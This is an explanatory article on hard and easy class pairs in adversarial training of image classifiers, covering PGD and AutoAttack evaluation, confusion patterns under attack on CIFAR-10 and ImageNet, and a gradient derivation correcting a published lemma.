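# Hard and Easy Class Pairs in Adversarial Training

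## Classifiers, attacks and adversarial training

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Someone who knows the model's inner workings can usually make it mislabel a picture with changes too small for a person to notice. In adversarial training, the main defence, developers attack their own images at every training step and train the model to label the altered versions correctly. Most of these attacks are untargeted, meaning they succeed with any wrong label. The wrong label tends to be one of a few classes that resemble the true one, so a dog is mislabelled as a cat far more often than as a truck. Dog and cat are called a hard class pair, and dog and truck an easy one. Some training methods treat hard and easy pairs differently.

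### From picture to probability

A neural classifier does its work in two stages. All the layers except the last turn the image x into a list of numbers h, its representation. The last layer holds one weight vector w_j for each class j and multiplies it with the representation, which gives a score called the logit:

z_j = w_j · h

The better h lines up with w_j, the higher the score. Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, therefore treat w_j as the prototype of class j. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

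p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

An invented model has three classes and represents each image with two numbers. Its prototypes are (1, 1) for dog, (1, 0) for cat and (−1, 1) for truck. A photograph of a dog has the representation (2, 1). The logits are 3 for dog, 2 for cat and −1 for truck, and softmax converts them to probabilities of 0.721, 0.265 and 0.013. The model labels the photograph correctly, with cat a clear second.

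The usual measure of how wrong the model is during training is the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model assigns to the true class y. For the dog photograph, the loss is −log 0.721, or about 0.33. It would be near zero if the model assigned nearly all its probability to dog, and about 2.3 if it assigned only a tenth. The logits of the wrong classes also affect the loss, because they appear in the denominator of p_y.

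### Attacks

Without a limit on the change, an attacker could replace the image with a picture of a truck. Researchers therefore set a perturbation limit, ε. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including cat, dog and truck. Its usual limit is 8/255, which means the attacker may change all the colour values of all the pixels at once, each by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range.

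An untargeted attack searches for a change within the limit that raises the loss on the true label. A targeted attack searches for a change that makes the model output a specific wrong label chosen in advance. Both usually use the gradient of a loss with respect to the input, which shows whether a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. An attack that uses only this information is called a first-order attack.

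The simplest is the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full allowance in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats this with a smaller step α and recomputes the gradient each time:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x_t, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the limit back within it. The attack often starts from a random point within the limit. PGD-20 is PGD with 20 steps. A targeted attack can instead take steps that reduce the loss on the chosen wrong label.

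To test how well PGD finds the worst change to an image, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five example images. The runs ended about as far apart as two randomly chosen points, yet their final losses were nearly the same. The researchers conjectured that no other first-order attack would do much better, so a model that could withstand PGD would withstand them all. The conjecture concerns how large the loss gets, and leaves open which wrong label an attacked image receives and whether cross-entropy is the best loss to maximize.

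### Training on attacked images

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

min_θ E[ max_(δ ∈ S) L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, δ for the change to the image, S for the set of allowed changes, and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximisation is the attack. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that the model gets x + δ where it would have had x. In practice a developer draws a batch of images, runs perhaps ten steps of PGD against the current weights, updates the weights on the result, and starts again with the next batch. The attacks have to be fresh because each update changes the model they exploit. All this is expensive, since every PGD step needs its own pass forward and back through the network. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, accordingly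 separate conventional adversarial training, with multi-step attacks, from "fast" versions that make do with a single step.

A second family of methods splits the loss in two. The best known is TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derived by dividing a model's error under attack into the errors it makes anyway and the errors that arise because an image lies too near a decision boundary. The resulting objective has an accuracy term and a weighted robustness term:

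CE( f(x), y ) + β · max_δ KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) )

CE is the cross-entropy on the clean image, and f(x) is the list of predicted probabilities for all classes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ_j f_j(x) · log( f_j(x) / f_j(x + δ) ), which is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ more. *SORA* (2026), a study of fast adversarial training, compares against TRADES using the usual CIFAR-10 settings of β = 6 and ten PGD steps that increase the KL term instead of the cross-entropy.

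Suppose an attack moves the earlier dog image's representation from (2, 1) to (2, −0.2). The probabilities become 0.446 for dog, 0.545 for cat and 0.008 for truck, so the predicted label changes from dog to cat. The training method of Mądry and colleagues would use the cross-entropy on the attacked image, about 0.81. TRADES would use the clean loss of 0.33 plus six times a divergence of 0.16, about 1.29, most of it from the divergence term. That term doesn't use the label, so it penalises any difference between the clean and attacked predictions, whether or not the clean prediction was right.

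### Testing a defence

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still labels correctly under a stated attack and perturbation limit. If the attack misses adversarial images that exist within that limit, the measured accuracy makes the model look more robust than it is. This often happens with PGD-20.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced the problem to two causes. The first is the fixed step size, with which the loss levels off after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. The second is the cross-entropy, which depends on the scale of the logits. Multiplying the dog's logits by 1,000 gives 3,000, 2,000 and −1,000. Scaling the logits this way changes none of the model's decisions, but the computer rounds the probability of dog to exactly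 one and the others to zero, so the gradient vanishes and PGD has no direction to follow. Something similar happened with one published defence, which had a robust accuracy of 79.67% under an attack on the cross-entropy but only 40.22% under Croce and Hein's full test.

Their test, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as safe only if all of them fail.

- **APGD-CE** is untargeted PGD on the cross-entropy, with a step size that starts large and halves when progress stalls. After each halving the search resumes from the best point so far.
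- **Targeted APGD-DLR** replaces the cross-entropy with a ratio of logit differences (DLR stands for difference of logits ratio). In its simpler, untargeted form the loss for the dog is −(3 − 2) / (3 − (−1)) = −0.25, and it is still −0.25 after multiplication by 1,000. The attack aims in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means every wrong class.
- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the label, again with nine targets.
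- **Square Attack** uses no gradient at all. It tries random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model, and so it can catch defences that merely spoil the gradient.

The change of loss matters more than the change of step size. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard variant of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, 54.00% under APGD on the same loss, and 48.53% under APGD on the DLR loss. Targeting particular classes also helped, with targeted APGD-DLR beating the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. When Croce and Hein ran the whole ensemble on 49 published models without random components, they found lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, and the gap was more than ten points in 13 cases.

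The gap between PGD and AutoAttack scores can reverse a ranking. Hou and colleagues compared methods on CIFAR-10 using ResNet-18, a small 18-layer network. TRADES scored 51.82% under PGD-20 and 47.32% under AutoAttack. GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images that an attack can easily flip, scored 54.85% and 35.90%, so it looks like the better method if only PGD-20 is used. Running PGD for more steps does not remove the gap. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% for its own fast method under PGD-50 and 42.43% under AutoAttack.

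*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports PGD-20 alongside AutoAttack. Not all four of AutoAttack's component attacks are useful on every model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) found that FAB and Square Attack broke nothing that the two APGD attacks had not already broken, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB as too weak to matter. On models without gradient problems, then, AutoAttack is more severe than PGD-20 mostly because its APGD attacks use a better loss and explicit targets.

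### What counts as a good score

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their lowest robust accuracy under any credible attack. Its maintainers treat AutoAttack and attacks tailored to a particular defence as complementary. The top model for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on clean images. It is a WideResNet-94-16, a very large network, trained with 300 million additional synthetic images.

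Two models have higher AutoAttack accuracy, but neither clearly sets a new record. MeanSparse, which adds an operation to that leading network, reaches 75.28%, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calls it the most robust model on that basis. RobustBench ranks it second because an APGD attack that works around the added operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% for a large vision transformer, but RobustBench does not list that model.

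Most research on class pairs uses much smaller networks and no additional images, and there the numbers are far lower.

| Model on CIFAR-10, limit about 8/255 | AutoAttack robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% |
| PreActResNet-18, ten-step PGD training | 46.95% |
| Best ResNet-18 on RobustBench without additional images | 52.48% |
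| WideResNet-34-10, TRADES | 53.08% |
| WideResNet-94-16, current leader | 73.71% |

The PreActResNet-18 figure comes from *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and the rest come from RobustBench. A figure in the high forties is therefore ordinary for a ResNet-18. The PreActResNet-18 figure varied by about half a point across three training runs, so a claimed improvement of that size on a small network needs repeated runs to support it.

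### Hard pairs, hard classes and hard examples

Hou and colleagues define hard and easy pairs by angle. For a given image they take the cosine of the angle between its representation and each wrong class's prototype. A high cosine makes a hard class pair, a low one an easy class pair. For the invented dog the cosine is 0.89 with cat and −0.32 with truck. The distances agree: the representation has to move 1 unit before cat draws level with dog, and 2 units before truck does. (Those are distances inside the model. How far the pixels have to move is another matter.)

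The definition has no cut-off, so hardness is a matter of degree. It also depends on the model and can change during training, because the representations and prototypes shift. Cat and dog look alike to people, but the pair is hard because image models generally represent them as similar.

Researchers also call single images and whole classes hard. A hard example is an image that the model gets wrong or nearly wrong, such as a dog half hidden behind a sofa. MART, a relative of TRADES, puts extra weight on misclassified images, and GAIRAT also weights images individually. A hard class is one the model does badly on overall. Xu and colleagues showed in 2021 that adversarial training produces hard classes even when every class has the same number of images, and they proposed adjusting weights and margins for each class.

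Weighting an example, a class or a pair has different effects. In the invented model, cat has 20 times the probability of truck. Doubling the weight of this one photograph, or of all dogs, doubles both the pressure to push cat away and the pressure to push truck away, so the ratio between them stays at 20 to 1. Only a weight on the pair can change that ratio. The literature doesn't always separate the terms this clearly. Hou and colleagues describe hard examples as data with similar representations and different labels, which partly describes a pair. Hard examples, classes and pairs also overlap in practice. If a model does badly on cats mainly because it mistakes them for dogs, then cat is a hard class because of one hard pair, and many of the hard examples will be pictures of cats.

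## Which classes attacked images end up in

If attacks favored no wrong label, each of the nine wrong labels for a CIFAR-10 image would account for about 11% of successful untargeted attacks. Hou and colleagues expect an uneven split, citing a 2017 argument by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner that an untargeted attack amounts to a faster way of running a targeted attack toward every wrong class and keeping the closest result. The closest wrong class for the invented dog photograph is cat, so the attack should end there rather than at truck.

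In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner leave out untargeted attacks because they consider them weaker. One of their tests, the "best case", attacks an image toward every wrong class and reports the easiest, though on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, they used only 100 random targets. This test is designed to find the closest class. PGD follows the gradient of a single loss, which doesn't guarantee that it reaches the closest class, so researchers have to measure where its images end up.

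A confusion matrix shows which classes attacked images end up in. It is a table with a row for each true class and a column for each label the model gives. The cell in the dog row and the cat column holds the number of dog images that the model labels as cats. That number can be divided by the total number of dog images or by the number of mislabelled ones, and the choice matters when comparing two models.

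### Pairs on CIFAR-10

Hou and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with PGD-20. A baseline model they call vanilla-trained classified over 40% of the cat images as dogs. It classified almost half of the dog images as cats according to their text, or over 40% according to their figure caption. A model trained with SPAT, their method that gives hard class pairs more weight, classified 30.6% of the dog images as cats.

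The share of all attacked dog images labeled as cats fell from over 40% to 30.6%. This could mean that the better model is better at telling dogs from cats, or only that it resists attacks better in general. Suppose the baseline labels 42% of attacked dogs as cats and another 18% as other wrong classes, while the better model labels 30.6% as cats and 13.4% as other wrong classes. Cats would then make up about 70% of the errors in both models, so the improvement would not be specific to telling dogs from cats.

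This pattern is well established. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, trained robust models on six datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, and computed a confusion matrix for each under attack. All six matrices were roughly symmetric, meaning that if a model often mistook one class for another, it often made the reverse mistake too. Classes that were often confused usually had similar shapes or belonged to the same broad group. Among photographed house numbers, 6 and 8 were often confused. In STL-10, which contains animals and vehicles, attacked dogs were almost never classified as trucks.

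In *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021) studied 19 published CIFAR-10 models that had been trained with various methods to resist attacks. They attacked the models using untargeted APGD with the DLR loss and averaged the resulting confusion matrices. Most errors fell in a few cells, again in symmetric pairs, including cat and dog, car and truck, plane and ship, and deer and frog. They attributed the last two pairs to similar backgrounds, since planes and ships otherwise have little in common. Under attack, some images received the same wrong label from every model. One was a golf cart, labeled as a car in the dataset, which all 19 models classified as a truck.

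Adversarial training seems to sharpen the grouping of classes into animals and vehicles. *Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (2021) compares a ResNet-18 trained with and without it. In the robust network, PGD-20 changed the predicted label of an animal image to another animal much more easily than to a vehicle. The boundary between the two groups was less clear in the ordinary network. Crossing between groups was also harder for targeted attacks toward each of the nine wrong classes, so the pattern is not merely a result of untargeted PGD not aiming for labels in the other group.

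Tian and colleagues tested what happens to attacked cat images when dog is not an available class. Under attack, one model classified 200 of the 1,000 test cats as dogs. The researchers then removed every dog from the training data, retrained the model and repeated the attack. The retrained model classified 119 of those 200 cats correctly and put the other 81 in other wrong classes. Retraining may have changed the model in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that dog was the only wrong class the attack could push most of these cats into.

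Some networks don't concentrate their errors in a few class pairs. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment of NeuroEvolution Approaches* (2022) reports how several CIFAR-10 networks misclassified images under a 50-step attack related to PGD. A WideResNet-28-10 spread the errors of each class over many labels, most often bird and cat, almost regardless of the true class. A network from DENSER, a method that designs architectures by simulated evolution, made errors in clusters, such as mistaking vehicles for other vehicles. The architecture or the training can therefore change how errors concentrate, even on the same images.

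### ImageNet

In a dataset with ten classes, an attacked image can end up in only nine wrong ones. ImageNet has 999 wrong classes for each image, many of them very similar to the right one, since more than a tenth of its classes are dog breeds.

The largest measurement comes from Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They used seven networks, from the early AlexNet to two vision transformers, and kept the 19,025 validation images that all seven labelled correctly. They then made adversarial versions of these images on one network and tested them on the others (transfer). This produced 289,244 adversarial examples that fooled another network. PGD generated 173,549 of them, and the rest came from an attack by Carlini and Wagner that keeps the overall change to the image small.

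Of these misclassified images, 71.1% received a label that was already among the top five for the unaltered image. One of those five is the correct class, so these errors fell on only four of the 999 possible wrong labels for each image. The top three, which include only two wrong labels, accounted for 59.6%. Errors also stayed within biological groups far more often than they would if spread evenly over the 999 wrong classes.

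| Group of the original image | Classes in the group | Errors that stayed in the group | Expected from an even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Primate | 20 | 56.8% | 1.9% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Arachnid | 9 | 52.3% | 0.8% |

Relative to chance, the figures for small groups are more remarkable than the canine figure, though the canine figure is the most striking at first sight. ImageNet has so many canine classes that 12.9% of canine images would stay canine if attacked images were spread evenly across classes. Arachnid images stayed arachnid about 65 times as often as an even spread would predict, while canine images stayed canine less than seven times as often.

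The study gives the number of top-five errors as 215,717, or approximately 71%, but 215,717 is 74.6% of 289,244. The count probably has one wrong digit, since 205,717 would give 71.1%.

A bigger reservation is that Ozbulak and colleagues made the attacks as targeted ones. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), a second paper on the same 19,025 images, explains the procedure. Each attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, with up to five choices per image, and the researchers checked whether any of the other six networks changed its label. An attack might push a husky toward teapot on one network, and a second network might then call it a malamute. That counts as an untargeted success because malamute was not the target. The 71.1% therefore describes how a network errs on perturbations made for another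 network.

Random noise or a change of contrast, within the same large limit of 38/255, also changed the label that at least one network gave to 9,615 of the images. Some of the transferred attacks may therefore have succeeded for reasons that have little to do with the attack, and in those cases classifying a husky as a malamute is an ordinary mistake.

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) avoid this problem in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* by attacking each network directly. They used four convolutional networks, 10,000 correctly labelled images and, for most attacks, a much tighter perturbation limit of about 10/255. On GoogLeNet, they separately tested 800 dog images from 117 breeds. PGD caused more than 85% of these to be classified as another breed, while an even spread across all classes would give under 12%. The result is close to the canine figure from the transfer study,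 despite the quite different design.

Attacked images end up in classes that the network represents as similar to the true class, though the two may not be similar in biology or meaning. Mopuri and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the last-layer weight vectors of every pair of ImageNet classes, which are in effect class prototypes. It was below 0.1 for 95% of pairs. Mixing bowl and eggnog have little in common as concepts, but eggnog photographs nearly always contain a bowl. Their cosine similarity was 0.25, and attacks did turn images of one class into the other.

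Both ImageNet studies tested standard networks from 2021 or earlier, without adversarial training, so their percentages can't be used to predict results for robust models or today's vision-language models. Tian and colleagues' confusion matrix for robust ImageNet models has the same symmetric pattern as those for their smaller datasets.

### Classes that attract errors from everywhere

A class pair covers two cells of the confusion matrix, one for images of the first class labeled as the second and one for the reverse. Adding up a class's column, leaving out the correct predictions, gives the total number of images from other classes that the model misclassifies as that class.

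Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, tracked these totals while training a ResNet-18. At several points in training, they attacked the CIFAR-10 training images with ten steps of untargeted PGD at 8/255 and computed the matrix. Attacked images ended up in some classes clearly more often than in others, and the classes that received the most also tended to have the lowest robust accuracy.

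Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, turned the column total into a measure, the class false positive score:

CFPS(j) = (images wrongly labelled j) / (all wrongly labelled images)

Medi and colleagues computed the score on CIFAR-10 for five adversarially trained networks of different sizes and for DINOv2, a large general-purpose vision model. The average score is 0.1 because CIFAR-10 has ten classes. Cat and airplane scored high on all six models. Bird, deer and dog scored low, although the models often misclassified images from those classes.

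That result is hard to reconcile with the symmetric matrices. If confusion were perfectly symmetric, every class would receive as many misclassified images as it loses, and a class that the model often gets wrong would have a high score. Bird, deer and dog lose more images than they receive. These scores appear to come from clean images, but PGD-20 at 8/255 produced a similar pattern. Deer kept the fewest correct labels of any class, while the errors were concentrated in the cat column. Targeted attacks also reached cat more easily than deer. Medi and colleagues suspect that cat images vary so much that the region the model assigns to cats borders those of almost all other classes.

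The airplane class is harder to explain. Medi, Jung and Keuper (2024) point out in *FAIR-TAT* that many images are misclassified as airplanes even though the class has fairly high robust accuracy, contrary to the tendency Sun and colleagues saw. Plain backgrounds may be part of the reason. When Tian and colleagues put a white background behind the cats in 1,000 images, the number that a robust model classified as airplanes rose from 18 to 39 on clean images and from 34 to 76 under attack.

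A class like cat complicates a method that treats classes in pairs. The dog–cat cell is large partly because dogs resemble cats and partly because attacked images from all classes tend to be classified as cat, and that cell alone is not enough to separate the two effects.

### How much depends on the attack

*M3C* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarially trained classifiers confuse the correct class with the same few others, in a highly similar pattern, under diverse attacks. The paper calls this consistent class confusion. Such consistency could let developers prepare a model for confusions in general, and the paper uses it as the basis for a training method intended for attacks that are new to the model.

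Earlier work by Tian and colleagues supports this, though it concerns whole classes. They tested four training methods on CIFAR-10 against five attacks, two of which used no gradients from the model under attack. Automobile was the most robust class and cat the least in all 20 combinations.

Attacks still differ in how far they move an image. DeepFool looks for the nearest decision boundary and stops just past it. In tests by Mopuri and colleagues, it nearly always swapped the two most probable labels, and the original label never fell below third place in any of 10,000 images. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label changes. On a 0-to-1 score of how far the original label drops in the ranking, DeepFool scored 0.02 on every network and PGD scored between 0.68 and 0.83. DeepFool's behavior fits Carlini and Wagner's argument almost exactly, while PGD can push an image past the nearest class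 into another.

An attacker can also compute a single perturbation and add it to every image. The errors then concentrate because the same perturbation tends to push images toward the same labels, whatever they show. On GoogLeNet, one such perturbation sent the 50,000 validation images into 17% of the classes, often ones unlike the image's original class.

Schwinn and colleagues suspected that ordinary untargeted attacks miss opportunities by returning to the same few classes. They designed a loss called Jitter, which adds random noise to the model's outputs during the attack so that the search explores other directions. They compared the resulting class pairs on only one model, where Jitter reached many more combinations of true and wrong class than APGD with the DLR loss. That comparison counts a combination even if only one image lands in it, so it shows which combinations an attack can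 reach but gives little information about how often. Jitter lowered accuracy further than the best rival loss on all 19 models, but by less than one percentage point on 15 of them. Some of the concentration in a few classes therefore comes from the attack method, but on most models a wider search causes few additional misclassifications.

### Attacked and clean confusions

A model that confuses cats with dogs under attack may already confuse them on unaltered images. Tian and colleagues published counts that let us check this for cats. They tested a robust model on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images of cats, first unaltered and then attacked with a version of PGD-20 that rescales the logits to find a clearer direction. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

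| Label given to the cat | Clean images | Attacked images | Share of clean errors | Share of errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 88 | 254 | 30% | 34% |
| Frog | 64 | 139 | 22% | 19% |
| Bird | 43 | 82 | 15% | 11% |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | 13% | 15% |
| Airplane | 18 | 34 | 6% | 5% |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | 5% | 7% |
| Truck | 14 | 33 | 5% | 4% |
| Ship | 6 | 14 | 2% | 2% |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 | 1% | 2% |
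| All wrong labels | 290 | 738 | 100% | 100% |

The attack multiplied the number of errors by two and a half but hardly changed how they were distributed across labels. Moving about 9% of the errors to other labels would make the distribution under attack match the one without it.

Some of the agreement is automatic, because the 738 include the 290 cats that the model got wrong without any attack. The other 448 are new errors. If the 290 all kept their wrong labels, 37% of the new errors were labeled dog, and frog and deer made up 17% each. The preference for dog is then a little stronger than in the clean errors, and dog is the most common wrong label by a wide margin.

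About a third of the mislabelled cats were labelled as dogs, roughly three times the 11% expected if the errors were spread evenly across the other classes. Of all cats, 25% were labelled as dogs, well below the 40% or more that Hou and colleagues saw on their baseline. The size of the effect evidently varies a good deal with the model and the attack.

The same relation appears in single images. According to *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, attacks that cause an error most often lead to the wrong class that had the highest probability on the clean image. The probabilities on the clean image are therefore a fairly good guide to where an attacked image will end up, even when the clean image is classified correctly.

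Errors on clean images do not reveal every confusion an attack can cause, though. Tian and colleagues coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that some digits shared a colour, then trained a robust model on these images. The colours had little influence on the model's errors on clean images, but they completely determined its confusions under attack, when it mistook digits for others with the same background regardless of shape. The model had learned to use background colour to classify digits.

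Backgrounds matter on photographs as well. Putting the white background behind the cats raised the number of correct labels only from 710 to 742 on clean images, but from 262 to 403 under attack. The number of attacked cats labeled as dogs fell from 254 to 136. The dog label now accounted for about 23% of the errors both with and without the attack, so the two profiles still matched for that label. They did not match for deer, which accounted for 5% of the clean errors and 13% of the errors under attack.

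## Why the loss gradient points toward confusable classes

The probabilities a model assigns to an unaltered image are a fairly good guide to the wrong label it will give under attack. This is because FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. The loss depends only on the probability of the true class, but its gradient is exactly a sum of one term for each wrong class, with the most weight on the wrong classes that have the highest probabilities.

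### Splitting the gradient by class

Written in logits, the loss for an image of class y is

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

An attacker needs to know how L changes when the pixels change, so ∇ here means the gradient with respect to the input. The first part of the loss contributes −∇z_y. For the second part, the derivative of the logarithm with respect to z_k is exp(z_k) divided by the whole sum, which is p_k. That part therefore contributes Σ_k p_k ∇z_k, where the sum includes the true class. Collecting the two terms in ∇z_y gives

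∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_(j≠y) p_j ∇z_j

Croce and Hein give the gradient in this form. One more step makes it easier to read. The probabilities add up to one, so 1 − p_y equals the sum of p_j over the wrong classes. Replacing 1 − p_y with that sum gives

∇L = Σ_(j≠y) p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y)

This identity holds exactly for any network with a softmax output and any image, including images the model misclassifies.

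Each bracket is the gradient of z_j − z_y, the difference between the logits of class j and the true class. For a photograph of a dog, the cat bracket is the direction in pixel space that most quickly raises cat's logit relative to dog's, and a targeted attack toward cat could follow it. The untargeted gradient is therefore a weighted sum of targeted directions, one for each wrong class, with each class's probability as its weight.

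### The false-class share

Dividing the weights by their total separates the size of the gradient from its direction:

∇L = (1 − p_y) · Σ_(j≠y) q_j ∇(z_j − z_y), with q_j = p_j / (1 − p_y)

The number q_j is the false-class share of class j, the part of the total wrong-class probability that this one class holds. Writing out the softmax in q_j cancels everything that involves the true class:

q_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_(k≠y) exp(z_k)

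Each wrong class's share is a softmax over the wrong classes alone. It depends only on the gaps between their logits, and a wrong class whose logit is one unit higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. Confidence in the true class affects only the factor in front, 1 − p_y.

Suppose a model gives a dog photograph the logits 4 for dog, 2 for cat, 0 for horse and −2 for truck. It assigns 86.5% of the probability to dog and 11.7% to cat. The three wrong classes share the remaining 13.5%, and cat holds 87% of that false-class weight, horse 12% and truck 2%. The table compares this case with four variations.

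| Change to the logits | Dog, cat, horse, truck | Probability of cat | All wrong classes | Cat's false-class share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 2, 0, −2 | 11.7% | 13.5% | 87% |
| Dog raised to 10 | 10, 2, 0, −2 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 87% |
| Cat up by 1, dog down by 1 | 3, 3, 0, −2 | 48.6% | 51.4% | 95% |
| All divided by 4 | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 | 27.6% | 54.5% | 51% |
| All multiplied by 4 | 16, 8, 0, −8 | 0.03% | 0.03% | Over 99.9% |

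In the second row, the model is almost certain of dog. If the pushes stay the same, the gradient is about 350 times smaller than in the first row but points in the same direction. FGSM and the usual form of PGD keep only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so the smaller size doesn't change their steps unless the computer rounds the gradient to zero.

Taking signs also prevents opposing classes from reducing the size of the step. Suppose that at one pixel the cat push is positive, while the horse and truck pushes are equally large but negative. The pixel moves by the full step in the direction that favors cat, whether cat's share is 87% or 51%.

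A class's influence on the gradient depends on the length of its push as well as its share. In the three-class model from the start, cat has 20 times the probability of truck, but the prototypes of dog and truck are 2 units apart, while those of dog and cat are 1 unit apart. Truck's push on the representation is therefore twice as long, which reduces cat's advantage in the gradient to 10 to 1. Similar classes have prototypes that are close together, so this effect generally reduces the influence of hard pairs. The exponential in the softmax usually outweighs it, since a difference of a few units in the logits can change the weight by a factor of ten or more.

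### Repeated steps

If the first step of PGD raises cat's logit by 1 and lowers dog's by 1, cat's share in the next gradient rises from 87% to 95%, as in the third row of the table. This change comes entirely from the rise in cat's logit, since lowering dog's logit only makes the gradient larger. A second step with the same effect would bring cat's share to 98%. Each step toward cat increases cat's share in the next gradient, so a small early lead tends to grow.

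This feedback can fail, so the calculation describes only a tendency. The pixels that raise cat's logit may also raise horse's, and once many pixels have reached the perturbation limit, the attack has less freedom to follow the gradient.

There is also some indirect evidence that the search narrows. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), which proposes a competing attack, reports that the points visited by APGD gradually became less spread out over 100 steps. However, APGD shortens its steps as it goes, which would bring the points closer together even if the attack were not settling on one class.

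### The scale of the logits

Raising the temperature means dividing all the logits by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax. This doesn't change the predicted label, but it shrinks the gaps between the wrong classes and spreads the gradient over more of them. In the example, dividing by 4 lowers cat's share from 87% to 51% and raises truck's from 2% to 19%. Multiplying by 4 instead leaves almost only the push toward cat. The gradient then has the same direction as that of Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the true one.

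Raising the temperature also fixes the rounding problem that very large logits cause. When Croce and Hein divided the logits of an affected CIFAR-10 model by a constant, the gradient no longer vanished, and PGD estimated the model's robustness much more accurately. Dividing the logits also changes the direction of the attack, because by the identity it redistributes the weight among the wrong classes.

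### A flawed proof and its repair

Hou and colleagues base their account of untargeted attacks on a result they call Lemma 1. It concerns an "oracle model" that labels all clean data correctly, and it gives the gradient for an image of class y as

∇L = [ Σ_(j≠y) p_j w_j ] ∇h

where ∇h describes how the representation changes with the pixels. From this they conclude that the attack moves toward a weighted combination of the wrong-class prototypes, and that the most probable wrong class dominates it.

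Their proof starts correctly and reaches the same expression as Croce and Hein's, with a true-class term whose coefficient is p_y − 1. It then sets p_y to 1 because it assumes the model is an oracle, and the true-class term disappears. But if p_y is 1, every other probability is 0, so the terms that the lemma keeps also disappear, and the gradient is zero and has no direction.

An oracle in the paper's sense doesn't need p_y = 1, because a model that gives dog 86.5% has still labeled the photograph correctly. Assuming only that p_y is close to 1 doesn't fix the lemma either. At p_y = 0.99, the coefficient of the true class is −0.01, and the coefficients of the wrong classes add up to 0.01. However confident the model is, the coefficient of the term that the proof discards is as large in magnitude as the sum of the coefficients it keeps.

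Because of the missing term, an attack that follows Lemma 1 can lower the loss instead of raising it. In the three-class model, the dog photograph has the representation (2, 1) and a loss of 0.33. The exact gradient with respect to the representation is about (−0.03, −0.27). A step of length 1 in that direction raises the loss to 0.70 and makes cat almost as likely as dog. Lemma 1 gives (0.25, 0.01) instead, which points roughly along cat's prototype. A step of length 1 in that direction lowers the loss to 0.30, so the model becomes more confident in the right answer. This happens because the prototypes of dog and cat overlap so much that moving toward cat's prototype raises dog's logit slightly more than cat's.

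The repair is to keep the true-class term and split it among the wrong classes, as in the derivation above. Every w_j in the lemma then becomes w_j − w_y:

∇L = [ Σ_(j≠y) p_j (w_j − w_y) ] ∇h

The weights p_j are the same as before, so Hou and colleagues' conclusion still follows. Wrong classes with higher logits get more weight, and if one has nearly all of the wrong classes' total weight, the untargeted attack is nearly a targeted one. The direction of each push changes, for example from "toward the cat prototype" to "toward cat and away from dog".

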